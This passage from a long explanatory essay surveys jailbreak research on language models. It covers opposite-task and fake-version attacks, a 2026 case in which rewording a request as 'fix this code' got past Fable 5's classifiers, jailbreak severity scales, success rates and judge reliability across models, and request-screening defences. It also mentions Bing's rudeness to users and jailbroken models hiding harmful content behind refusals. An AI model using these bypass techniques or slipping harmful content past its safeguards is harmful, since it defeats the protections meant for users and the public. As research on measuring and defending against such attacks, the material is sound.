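which is 1 in 1,025 after ten. The chance of ever seeing a "B" is only 50%, however long the conversation lasts. Another commenter replied that a model can take in only a limited amount of text. If it could see only the last ten letters, the probability would never fall below 1 in 1,025, and a "B" would turn up sooner or later. Nardo accepted that the change is not inevitable.

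The evidence consists mostly of anecdotes about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had been rude to users in early 2023, and of jailbreaks that cast the model as a rebel. One commenter called this evidence weak because Bing's behaviour might have come from poor training and ChatGPT seemed to have become harder to manipulate with more training. The commenter also objected that the essay did not separate the proposed effect from more capable models' ability to follow stranger requests. Another commenter found that ChatGPT gave one harmful answer in its rebel role and then went back to behaving well. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a reply on the same forum, argues that the effect should not occur for a simple property when both it and its opposite are already common in the training data.

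Another commenter proposed testing this by comparing models before and after safety training. Klerings and colleagues' experiment with three copies of Llama comes fairly close to that test, and the copy with no safety examples gave harmful answers most often. This result doesn't support the effect, but it doesn't rule it out either, because the experiment did not try to bring out an opposite character.

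*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the idea a precise mathematical form. It treats a model as a combination of simpler agents, each a probability distribution over outcomes, and proves that drawing out a bad agent and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening a good one does. The theorem is about idealised distributions and doesn't show that chatbots behave this way.

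### Learning from text a model should avoid

Training a model not to produce something may also teach it the thing itself. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested this on Pythia-160M, a very small open model, using random passwords of 16 symbols drawn from a set of 26. Roger trained the model to avoid 2,560 passwords after the label "regular". The model also learned to produce 95% of them after the label "reverse". Roger then checked whether it would produce the other 128 after "reverse", although its training had only ever discouraged them.

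It did so very slightly. At the best point in training, the average probability of each correct symbol was 13% above chance, or about 4.3% instead of 3.8%. This amounts to about 2.8 of the 75 bits in a password, too little for anyone to recover one. The effect appeared in all eight runs and is unlikely to be an accident, but it appeared only in some models, only when the untouched passwords made up less than a quarter of the total, and only when Roger kept half of the network fixed during part of the training. The paper is inconsistent about which half.

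Roger doubts that jailbreaks work this way. Models could already produce harmful content before their safety training, so a jailbreak only has to bypass what that training added. The password result would matter if the examples of what to refuse contained something the model had never seen elsewhere, such as a leaked password or a newly discovered security flaw.

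## The "fix this code" dispute of June 2026

A dispute between Anthropic and the US government in June 2026 centred on how much a purely protective answer reveals, which Sachdeva and colleagues did not measure. Researchers at Amazon had found that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused to look for security flaws in some software but would repair the same software when asked. The government treated this as a jailbreak and restricted the model, and Anthropic took it offline worldwide for nearly three weeks.

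### The Amazon test

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for everyone, so it had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and calls this its safety margin.

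Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon researchers' report at Anthropic's request and has given the fullest public account of the test. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source software with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the patches. Moussouris told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended" and that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

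Anthropic's description differs in one respect, adding that in one case the model produced code showing how someone could exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only tests of the patches.

### The export controls

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding first, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

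Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or because the government asked. In its public statement, Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

On 12 June the government demanded that Anthropic act within 90 minutes. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave no details beyond a "national security threat". An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model.

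The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. The government seems to have intended this. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the order meant the model couldn't stay available, the Wall Street Journal reported.

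### The arguments on each side

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave the administration's version the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei declined. Sacks pointed out that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and argued that a bypass giving access to such a weapon had to be serious.

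Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the flaws were minor ones that other public models could find without any bypass. In later, more thorough tests, it found that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 security professionals made much the same argument in an open letter. Most of them hadn't seen the Amazon report, so their letter is evidence about what other models can do rather than about the test.

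Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that there had been any bypass. In her view, defenders need a model that will fix bugs, explain why the fixes matter and write tests to confirm that they work. She argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence.

The government gave its fullest on-the-record statement in July. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler also confirmed there had been no review across government departments, and said the law didn't require one. Semafor had reported another possible motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

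In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi sides with Moussouris but also gives a good argument for the government's position. If a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the worrying part is that it got out. Similarly, what Fable 5 found in Amazon's examples was harmless, but that doesn't show the same request would be harmless with other software. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't resolve this concern, because it covers only flaws those models could find.

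The same post proposes an experiment to test whether the "fix this code" request gives attackers a real advantage. Researchers would take real, unrepaired software in which Mythos had found a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not find. People who didn't know where the flaw was would then try to exploit it, some using Fable 5 with the request and others using the weaker models. If the Fable 5 users did better, the request would be giving attackers that advantage.

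### Whether a model can repair a flaw without revealing it

Locating, repairing, testing and exploiting a software flaw are different acts, and a safeguard can treat them differently. If the latch on a bakery's back door doesn't catch, someone can notice the fault, replace the latch, check that the new one holds, or get in before the repair and steal the takings. The table compares the four acts with the rules that Anthropic published for Fable 5's classifiers after the dispute.

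| Activity | What the answer gives the asker | Rule for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Locating a flaw | Where the fault is | Block if other widely available models couldn't find it; otherwise allow in principle, though the safety margin still blocks many requests |
| Repairing a flaw | A corrected version and, by comparison, where the fault was | Allow if the flaw is simple or already identified |
| Testing the repair | Evidence that the fault has gone | No separate rule, but debugging is allowed |
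| Exploiting a flaw | A way to use the fault | Block |

A model can't correctly repair code for someone who has the original without revealing the fault. If a recipe says to mix the yeast into boiling water and the corrected version says warm water, anyone who compares the two can see the mistake. Leaving out the explanation or hiding the correction among dozens of harmless changes would slow an attacker down, but it would also make the repair harder for an honest programmer to check. This is the shared-knowledge argument in a case where the protective answer does contain part of the harmful one. Anthropic accepts the point and notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a published patch.

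A repair shows an attacker where a flaw is, which is new information only if the flaw wasn't already public. Correcting a flaw that nobody had noticed amounts to discovering it. Anthropic therefore tries to block only the discovery of flaws that other models would miss. This limit is hard to apply to a request such as "fix this code", which doesn't mention a flaw. A classifier would have to estimate how hard the flaw was to find, perhaps only after the model had found it.

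Testing a repair can resemble exploiting the flaw. To check the new latch, the baker pushes the door, and the same push would have opened it the day before. A useful test must fail on the faulty version, so it often has to do something that would have worked against the flaw. If Moussouris and Anthropic mean the same output, this may be why Moussouris describes test scripts and Anthropic describes a demonstration of an exploit. Neither is a complete attack, which would also require reaching someone else's unrepaired system and doing something harmful there.

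A model can therefore refuse to write an attack and still repair the flaw, but the repair reveals where the flaw is. The developer has to decide whose code the model will repair and how obscure the flaws may be. Anthropic says that whether the riskier kinds of security work are legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and with what authorisation, and a chatbot can rarely check either. Anyone can submit open-source code for repair, including people who don't intend to install the fix.

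### What Anthropic changed

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick gave the reasons in a letter seen by Reuters. DW reports that they included a commitment by Anthropic to detect and address security risks proactively.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure doesn't show how well it would handle a differently worded request. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the new safeguards and the ones in place when the government imposed the controls. By Anthropic's account, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

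The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that this is the harm she predicted, because routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same flaws and reproduce the same exploit. So unless Opus 4.8 refuses, users can still get the information in Amazon's report, and the block withholds only what Fable 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't. That includes finding the flaws that matter most to both attackers and defenders.

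### Proposals for grading jailbreaks

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because nobody had an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which the Washington think tank published on 26 June, proposed judging each one by four things:

- how many kinds of request it works on;
- whether it works only for a single exchange or also in longer conversations and tasks that the model carries out on its own;
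- how dangerous the resulting material is, compared with what people can already get;
- how many people could obtain or reproduce it.

Under this proposal, government bodies would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and match the response to the risk.

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack would need and how easily others could learn the method. Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it.

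A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools provide is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, but it would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects it.

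Based on Anthropic's test results, "fix this code" would also rate zero. Someone who shared Sacks's view could object that the rating measures what the model produced in one test, while the concern was what else it might produce. The request could work on almost any code, which should count for a lot under the second criterion, but assessors never consider that criterion if the first is rated zero. The rating's reliability therefore depends on which software they choose for measuring the attacker's gain.

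Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) also objects that the draft ignores how a model is used, though the same jailbreak matters far more in a model that controls a company's systems than in a customer-service chatbot. It argues that a scale run by the companies whose models it grades will struggle to win trust, and favors having an independent standards body run it.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed its own rating system. The system grades jailbreaks by the capabilities they add, their scope and how easy they are to deploy, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's, and the objection to companies grading their own models also applies to an industry body.

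## Whether more capable models are more vulnerable, and how far the tests can be trusted

Under the proposed rating systems, a jailbreak is more serious the more it adds to what an attacker can do, so the same jailbreak is usually more serious in a stronger model. The three explanations differ on whether stronger models are also easier to jailbreak.

If fake-version requests work because models are bad at making up false answers, they should work less often as models get better at making them up. If opposite-task requests work because models understand opposites, better models should be more vulnerable. If success depends on which requests a developer included in safety training, it should vary a lot between developers and little with model size.

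These predictions are hard to test with success rates alone, because a success rate is roughly the product of two shares:

success rate = share of requests answered × share of those answers that are harmful.

For Zhou and colleagues' fake-version attack on GPT-4, the two shares were 96.3% and about 77%. Safety training mostly affects whether a model answers, and ability mostly affects what it writes. If a model became both better at lying and more willing to answer, the two changes could offset each other and leave the attack's success rate almost the same.

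### Larger and smaller models of the same family

Sachdeva and colleagues tried POATE, their opposite-task attack, on a smaller and a larger model from each of five families: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2, Phi-3 and OpenAI's GPT series. The larger models were more vulnerable, with average success rates about 12 percentage points higher on AdvBench, 8 on XSTest and 10 on MaliciousInstructions.

Comparisons between different sizes of the same model are the best evidence that greater capability makes models more vulnerable, because developers usually train the sizes in much the same way. The GPT pair is an exception, because OpenAI could have changed its safety training between the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

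The effect is modest. Each benchmark had 50 requests, so an average gap of 12 points across five pairs means about 30 more successes out of 250. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap of more than 7 points about one time in ten. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the results of all three benchmarks together, but five pairs are too few to show that the pattern holds for models in general.

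It is also unclear whether larger models refused less often or gave harmful answers more often when they did respond. Sachdeva and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B refused 28% of the time under POATE and that the attack's success rate on AdvBench was 72%. If both figures come from the same test, this small model wrote something harmful every time it answered, and a larger model could have a higher success rate only by refusing less often. That would fit part of the researchers' explanation, that larger models follow instructions better, but it would have little to do with a deeper grasp of opposites.

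Larger models can also be more vulnerable to attacks that don't involve opposites. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that success rates rose with model size for attacks that an automated search optimises against the model. The rise was smaller for GPT models, which the paper attributes to stronger safety training. POATE's size effect therefore fits the shared-knowledge explanation, but it also fits others.

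### The fake-version attack on newer models

When Sachdeva and colleagues re-tested the fake-version attack, it never worked on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Phi-3-mini, but it succeeded on 56% to 90% of requests to GPT-4o, depending on the benchmark.

The strongest of the five models was by far the most vulnerable, which suggests that the attack doesn't rely on a lack of ability. But the models came from four companies and differed in training as well as ability, so training could also explain the result.

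A rate of zero can mean that a model refused or that it wrote a harmless fake. Refusal seems more likely, since Llama 3, a close relative of two of these models, had often refused such requests. Huan and colleagues also found that larger models lie better, so it would be surprising if three small models had produced a harmless fake every time. If the zeros are refusals, they don't measure how well these models can lie.

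Being small doesn't make a model immune either. In the original experiment, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on Vicuna-7B, which is the same size as Llama-2-7B. The two teams used different requests and judges, but that can hardly explain the difference between 90% and zero, so training is the more plausible cause.

OpenAI's models allow a rough comparison over time. The attack succeeded on 88% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 74% of those to GPT-4 in the original experiment, and on an average of 73% of those to GPT-4o in the re-test. If better models stopped leaking the truth by accident, we would expect a steeper fall. The rate could have stayed high because newer models write convincing fakes that stay close to the truth, or because they still can't make up long false procedures.

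### Tests on more recent models

No one has published a good comparison of inverted requests across the models of 2026, but there are results for jailbreaks in general. *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with a program that chooses among 16 ways of rewriting a harmful request and makes up to ten attempts. One of the 16 is "semantic reversal", which the paper groups with encodings and character changes, so it may be closer to writing text backwards than to an inverted request.

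For five of the models, the program then analyzed its failures, generated new rewritings and tried up to 20 of them on each request that had not yet succeeded. The table gives the success rates on AdvBench.

| Model | Up to 10 attempts | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.9% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.9% | 100% |
| MAGIC-14B | 95.6% | not tested |
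| GLM 5.2 | 66.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.4% | 75.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.9% | 51.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 62.5% |

GPT-5.4 is more capable than GPT-4.1 and resisted the attacks far better. But the attacks succeeded almost every time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is also a 2026 model. Differences this large between models of the same generation point to the developers' safety work, and they are much larger than the 8 to 12 points that model size added in the POATE tests.

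GPT-5.4's low rate was due in large part to the particular rewritings used in the first stage. An older attack, in which another model keeps rewording the request, succeeded on 29.4% of requests within the same limit of ten attempts. New rewritings and more attempts then raised the program's rate to 62.5%. Mismatched generalization would produce this pattern in a strong model, which would resist familiar kinds of request well but unfamiliar ones much less.

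Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, using two attacks. In the persuasion attack, another model rewords each request once, using techniques such as an appeal to authority. In the search attack, it tries many versions and builds on the most promising. Five judge models from different companies then reviewed the apparent successes, and Franco counted only those that at least four confirmed.

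| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Share of attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Search, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

Fable 5 was more robust than the weaker Opus 4.8, but Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, was the least robust of the three. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the drop from Fable 5. Franco trusts the direction of that change more than its size.

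The last two rows show why it matters whether a model replies less often or resists more when it does reply. Under the search attack, Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 almost disappears when we count only the attempts each model answered. The advantage came mainly from Fable 5 replying less often, and some of the missing replies may be due to the separate classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside it. Under persuasion, the gap remains among answered attempts, so Fable 5 was harder to persuade even when it replied.

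Fixed disguises, such as codes and stock role play, succeeded in only 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Most of the attacks that still worked used ordinary language to put the request in a different context. Inverted requests also do this, but Franco did not test them, so the 3% and 8% figures don't measure their success rate.

### Repeated attempts and small samples

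Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published success rates are not comparable because they measure different things. In one study they examined, a team reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival attack, but it had picked the most promising of 392 answers per request for its own attack and taken only one answer per request for the rival.

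Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama-2-7B 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study with the same requests and a similar number of attempts, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88%. That is only slightly better than repeating the unchanged requests, although the two studies used different judges.

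Some of those requests were not really harmful, such as one that asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of ten requests about political activity, the researchers thought only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy forbids. A model that answers such requests looks unsafe, even though answering them is not wrong.

Neither problem can explain the main results for inverted requests. POATE got two attempts and succeeded 57% of the time on average. Direct requests succeeded at most 4% of the time on any benchmark, which would rise to about 8% with two independent attempts. Zhou and colleagues used three background stories. In their test, direct requests succeeded most often on Gemini-Pro, at 6%, which would rise to 17% with three attempts, compared with 73% for the fake-version attack. Repetition matters more for Wen and colleagues' figures, which allow up to 30 attempts.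 A fair control would send each plain request the same number of times.

Small samples make it risky to compare individual models. Souly and colleagues calculate that a benchmark of 313 requests can measure an attack's average score to within about 5 points, with 90% confidence in the worst case. For Sachdeva and colleagues' benchmarks, which have 50 requests each, the same formula gives about 12 points. POATE's 74% and the fake-version attack's 72% on GPT-4o are therefore too close to tell apart, but a difference between 72% and zero is well outside the margin of error.

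### How much depends on the judge

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four automated judges on the same 596 answers, which people had already labelled. The paper's error rates let us calculate the success rate each judge would have reported.

| Judge | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|
| Human majority | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier, a model trained for judging | 53% |
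| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% |

The last three are small general-purpose models that Gao simply asked for a verdict, without tuning the wording of the question. Larger judges do better but still make mistakes. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a GPT-4 judge agreed with human labels on 81% of answers when the target models had no added defences. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which also used small models, concludes that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

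A judge's false positives and missed successes can partly cancel out in the overall success rate. Mu compared six judging methods on answers that human readers had labelled, including the set of 330 in which the readers had accepted 73 as successful. The JailbreakBench judge classified 85.5% of those 330 correctly. Its published scores imply that it flagged about 85 answers as successful, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. The resulting success rate of 26% is close to the readers' 22%, but more than a third of the answers it flagged were not successes.

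Such errors can create a difference between models where none exists. Suppose that a share *r* of a model's answers are harmful, and that the judge catches a share *t* of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones. The measured success rate is then

*tr* + *f*(1 − *r*).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each give harmful answers 50% of the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of the second model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%.

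That 14-point gap is larger than the whole effect of model size for POATE. Larger models tend to write longer and more fluent answers, in which a judge might recognise harmful content more easily. Sachdeva and colleagues required a human reader to agree with GPT-4, which protects against false alarms but not against harmful answers that GPT-4 missed. We don't know whether their judges' errors varied with model size, but it would take little work to find out by checking a labelled sample for each model.

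### Answers that mix safe and unsafe content

Requests other than opposite-task ones also lead to mixed answers, which GPT-4 had struggled to rate for Sachdeva and colleagues. In a sample of answers that Franco's judges had unanimously confirmed as harmful, roughly a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied what the attacker wanted. One answer called the request emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". The model put the harmful content into that form without being asked for a list of things to avoid. Franco warns against judging such answers by their opening lines. Gao likewise found that small judge models often missed harmful content that followed a refusal, and the opening refusal misled a human reader twice.

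Which model looks most vulnerable can depend on how many of the five judges must agree that an attack succeeded. If one vote is enough, attacks succeed slightly more often against Opus 4.8 (10.4%) than against Fable 5.1 (9.9%). If all five must agree, the rates are 1.4% for Opus 4.8 and 4.1% for Fable 5.1.

A similar problem arises when an answer is only partly helpful. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, the attack had a 3.0% success rate against GLM 5.2, yet the model's answers averaged 0.74 out of 1 on a separate harmfulness score. GPT-4o judged the answers for both measures. The success rate counted only answers rated 5 out of 5, and 57 of the 67 answers received a 3 or a 4, so a developer who saw only the success rate would think the attack had failed.

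The most accurate judge in Mu's comparison, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and checks how far the answer deals with each. This should suit mixed answers, because protective advice would count only if it answered one of the harmful questions. JADES wrongly flagged only 3.9% of the harmless answers among the 330. But neither of the two sets of answers in the comparison came from inverted requests, so its accuracy on those is still unknown.

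### Whether the harmful answers are correct

A judge that recognises harmful content may still not know whether it is true. Souly and colleagues designed their own judge, StrongREJECT, to measure how useful an answer is to an attacker. It decides whether the model refused and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

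where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise.

Compared with five human readers' ratings of 1,361 answers, StrongREJECT's scores were on average only 0.01 too high. Scores from a GPT-4 judge that rated harm from 1 to 5, much like Zhou and colleagues' judge, were 0.21 too high, and scores based on searching for refusal phrases were 0.48 too high. Zhou and colleagues counted only the top rating as a success, which should have reduced this bias, but nobody has measured by how much.

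StrongREJECT is an improvement for most attacks, but it can overrate answers to fake-version requests. These requests ask for a convincing falsehood, and StrongREJECT measures how specific and convincing an answer is without checking whether it is true. The bread recipe with boiling water is specific and might convince an experienced baker, so it could score close to 1 even though the bread would not rise.

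Souly and colleagues also noticed that jailbreaks tended to make models less able. They applied 37 jailbreaks to harmless exam questions, and the ones that were best at preventing refusals tended to lower GPT-4o's marks the most. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss directly. They made models refuse harmless questions about maths and biology, used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and checked the results against the known answers. This is the same idea as teaching an assistant to withhold a bread recipe. They define the jailbreak tax as

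(normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy,

counting only questions that the jailbroken model answered.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of school maths problems. One jailbreak cut that by 91%, to about 8%, while another barely changed it. How often a jailbreak got an answer did not predict how good the answers were. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got past the refusals more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Larger models did no better, and Llama 3.1 405B lost about as much accuracy as the 8B version.

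Newer results differ on that last point. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Nineteen of the jailbreaks use codes, so part of this difference comes from stronger models reading codes better. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. In an early test of a longer, autonomous task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals still lost 40%.

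Neither team tested inverted requests, but Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy more when they added more text, and that those without codes reduced it little in most of the stronger models. Opposite-task requests are short and in plain language, so when a strong model answers one, the harmful part is probably about as accurate as the model can make it. If so, newer generations of models would produce more usable harmful content even if the success rate stayed the same.

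The same reasoning doesn't apply to fake-version requests, because they ask the model to get something wrong. Low accuracy could then mean that the attack failed, or that the model wrote a good fake with one bad step. Researchers could tell which by sending fake-version requests to Nikolić and colleagues' maths models, but they would have to mark every line of the working. If they marked only the final answer, a solution with nine correct lines and a wrong total would count as a complete failure.

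## Defences that examine the request

A company that builds on someone else's model often can't retrain it, but it can screen or change each request before the model answers. These defences work only if attacks have some feature that sets them apart, such as garbled text or wording that stops working after a small change. Researchers designed many of these defences against attacks that attach strings of odd characters to a harmful request. Inverted requests are short and in plain language, so they often lack such features.

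Zhou and colleagues tested three such defences against their fake-version attack. Sachdeva and colleagues tested nine, including two of their own, against POATE, their opposite-task attack. The table gives the attack success rates, and a dash means the team did not run that test.

| Defence | Fake-version, GPT-4 | Fake-version, Llama-3-8B | Fake-version, average of five models | POATE, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
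| None | 73.8% | 24.4% | 69.9% | 57.3% |
| Perplexity filter | 70.0% | 22.5% | 66.5% | 57.3% |
| Paraphrasing | 42.5% | 31.9% | 49.4% | 43.3% |
| Retokenization | 46.9% | 21.9% | 40.2% | – |
| System prompt | – | – | – | 34.3% |
| Self-reminder | – | – | – | 31.6% |
| Examples of refusals | – | – | – | 29.3% |
| SafeDecoding | – | – | – | 22.3% |
| SmoothLLM | – | – | – | 10.2% |
| Intent-Aware reasoning | – | – | – | 4.0% |
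| Reverse Thinking | – | – | – | 3.1% |

The POATE figures are averages over three benchmarks and five models, but the SafeDecoding and SmoothLLM figures exclude GPT-4o. On the other four models, POATE succeeded 53.5% of the time without a defence.

### Odd text and fragile wording

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model rates as improbable. If the model gives the successive pieces of a text the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>, the perplexity is

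exp(−(log *p*<sub>1</sub> + log *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + log *p*<sub>n</sub>) / *n*).

If each piece of a text had a 1 in 50 chance of coming next, the text has a perplexity of 50. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites a finding that nearly 90% of the odd-character strings from one well-known attack have a perplexity above 1,000.

Inverted requests read like normal text, and a perplexity filter measures how odd a text is, not what it asks for. The filter did not change any of POATE's 15 results (five models on three benchmarks), and it stopped only about 7 of Zhou and colleagues' 160 fake-version requests. Zhou and colleagues set the limit at the highest perplexity of any direct request in AdvBench, so their filter would also let through every plainly worded harmful request in that benchmark.

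Such filters also block harmless text. In *SecurityLingua*, Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025) used one to screen ordinary exam questions sent to GPT-4. The filter blocked 8.3% of the questions on average, and 18.6% of the school maths problems.

Paraphrasing has another model reword the request, in case the attack depends on its exact words. Zhou and colleagues expected this to fail because the reworded prompt would still request a fake procedure. But it was the most effective of their three defences on GPT-4, mainly because GPT-4 refused more often, answering 65.6% of requests instead of 96.3%. They suggest that small changes in how a request describes the harmful act can affect a model's safeguards. The paraphraser, GPT-3.5, has safety training of its own, so it may also have toned down some requests.

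Paraphrasing made the attack more successful on Llama-3. The paraphraser often replaced "fake" with words such as "flawed" or "invalid", and Llama-3 refused requests containing those words less often.

Retokenization breaks words into unusual pieces, so that "recipe" might reach the model as "re ci pe". It cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 90.0% to 31.9%, although Vicuna still answered 92.5% of the requests. The defence seems to have made the answers worse without making the model refuse much more often. On Llama-3 it raised the share of requests answered from 46.3% to 73.1%, while the success rate fell slightly. *SAID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested retokenization on harmless everyday requests and found that it lowered the average quality of Llama-2-7B's answers from 4.06 to 3.27 out of 5.

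SmoothLLM makes several copies of a request, changes random characters in each and has the model answer all of them. If the model refuses most of the copies, the system treats the request as an attack. Suppose random typos break the attack in any one copy with probability *α*. The chance that they break it in at least half of *N* copies is

Σ C(*N*, *t*) *α*<sup>*t*</sup> (1 − *α*)<sup>*N* − *t*</sup>, summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*,

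where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies from *N*. With ten copies, an *α* of 80% gives a 99% chance of blocking the attack, but an *α* of 20% gives only 3%. The vote makes a fragile attack fail almost every time and hardly affects a sturdy one.

SmoothLLM, which adds typos to a request, cut POATE's success rate by about 81%, and to zero on Llama-3.1-8B. This is surprising because a few typos don't change what an inverted request is asking for. Sachdeva and colleagues don't explain the result. The typos may have made it harder for models to work out the contrast, or models may have refused because the text looked tampered with. The second explanation has some support, because the service through which the team used GPT-4o rejected the altered requests outright.

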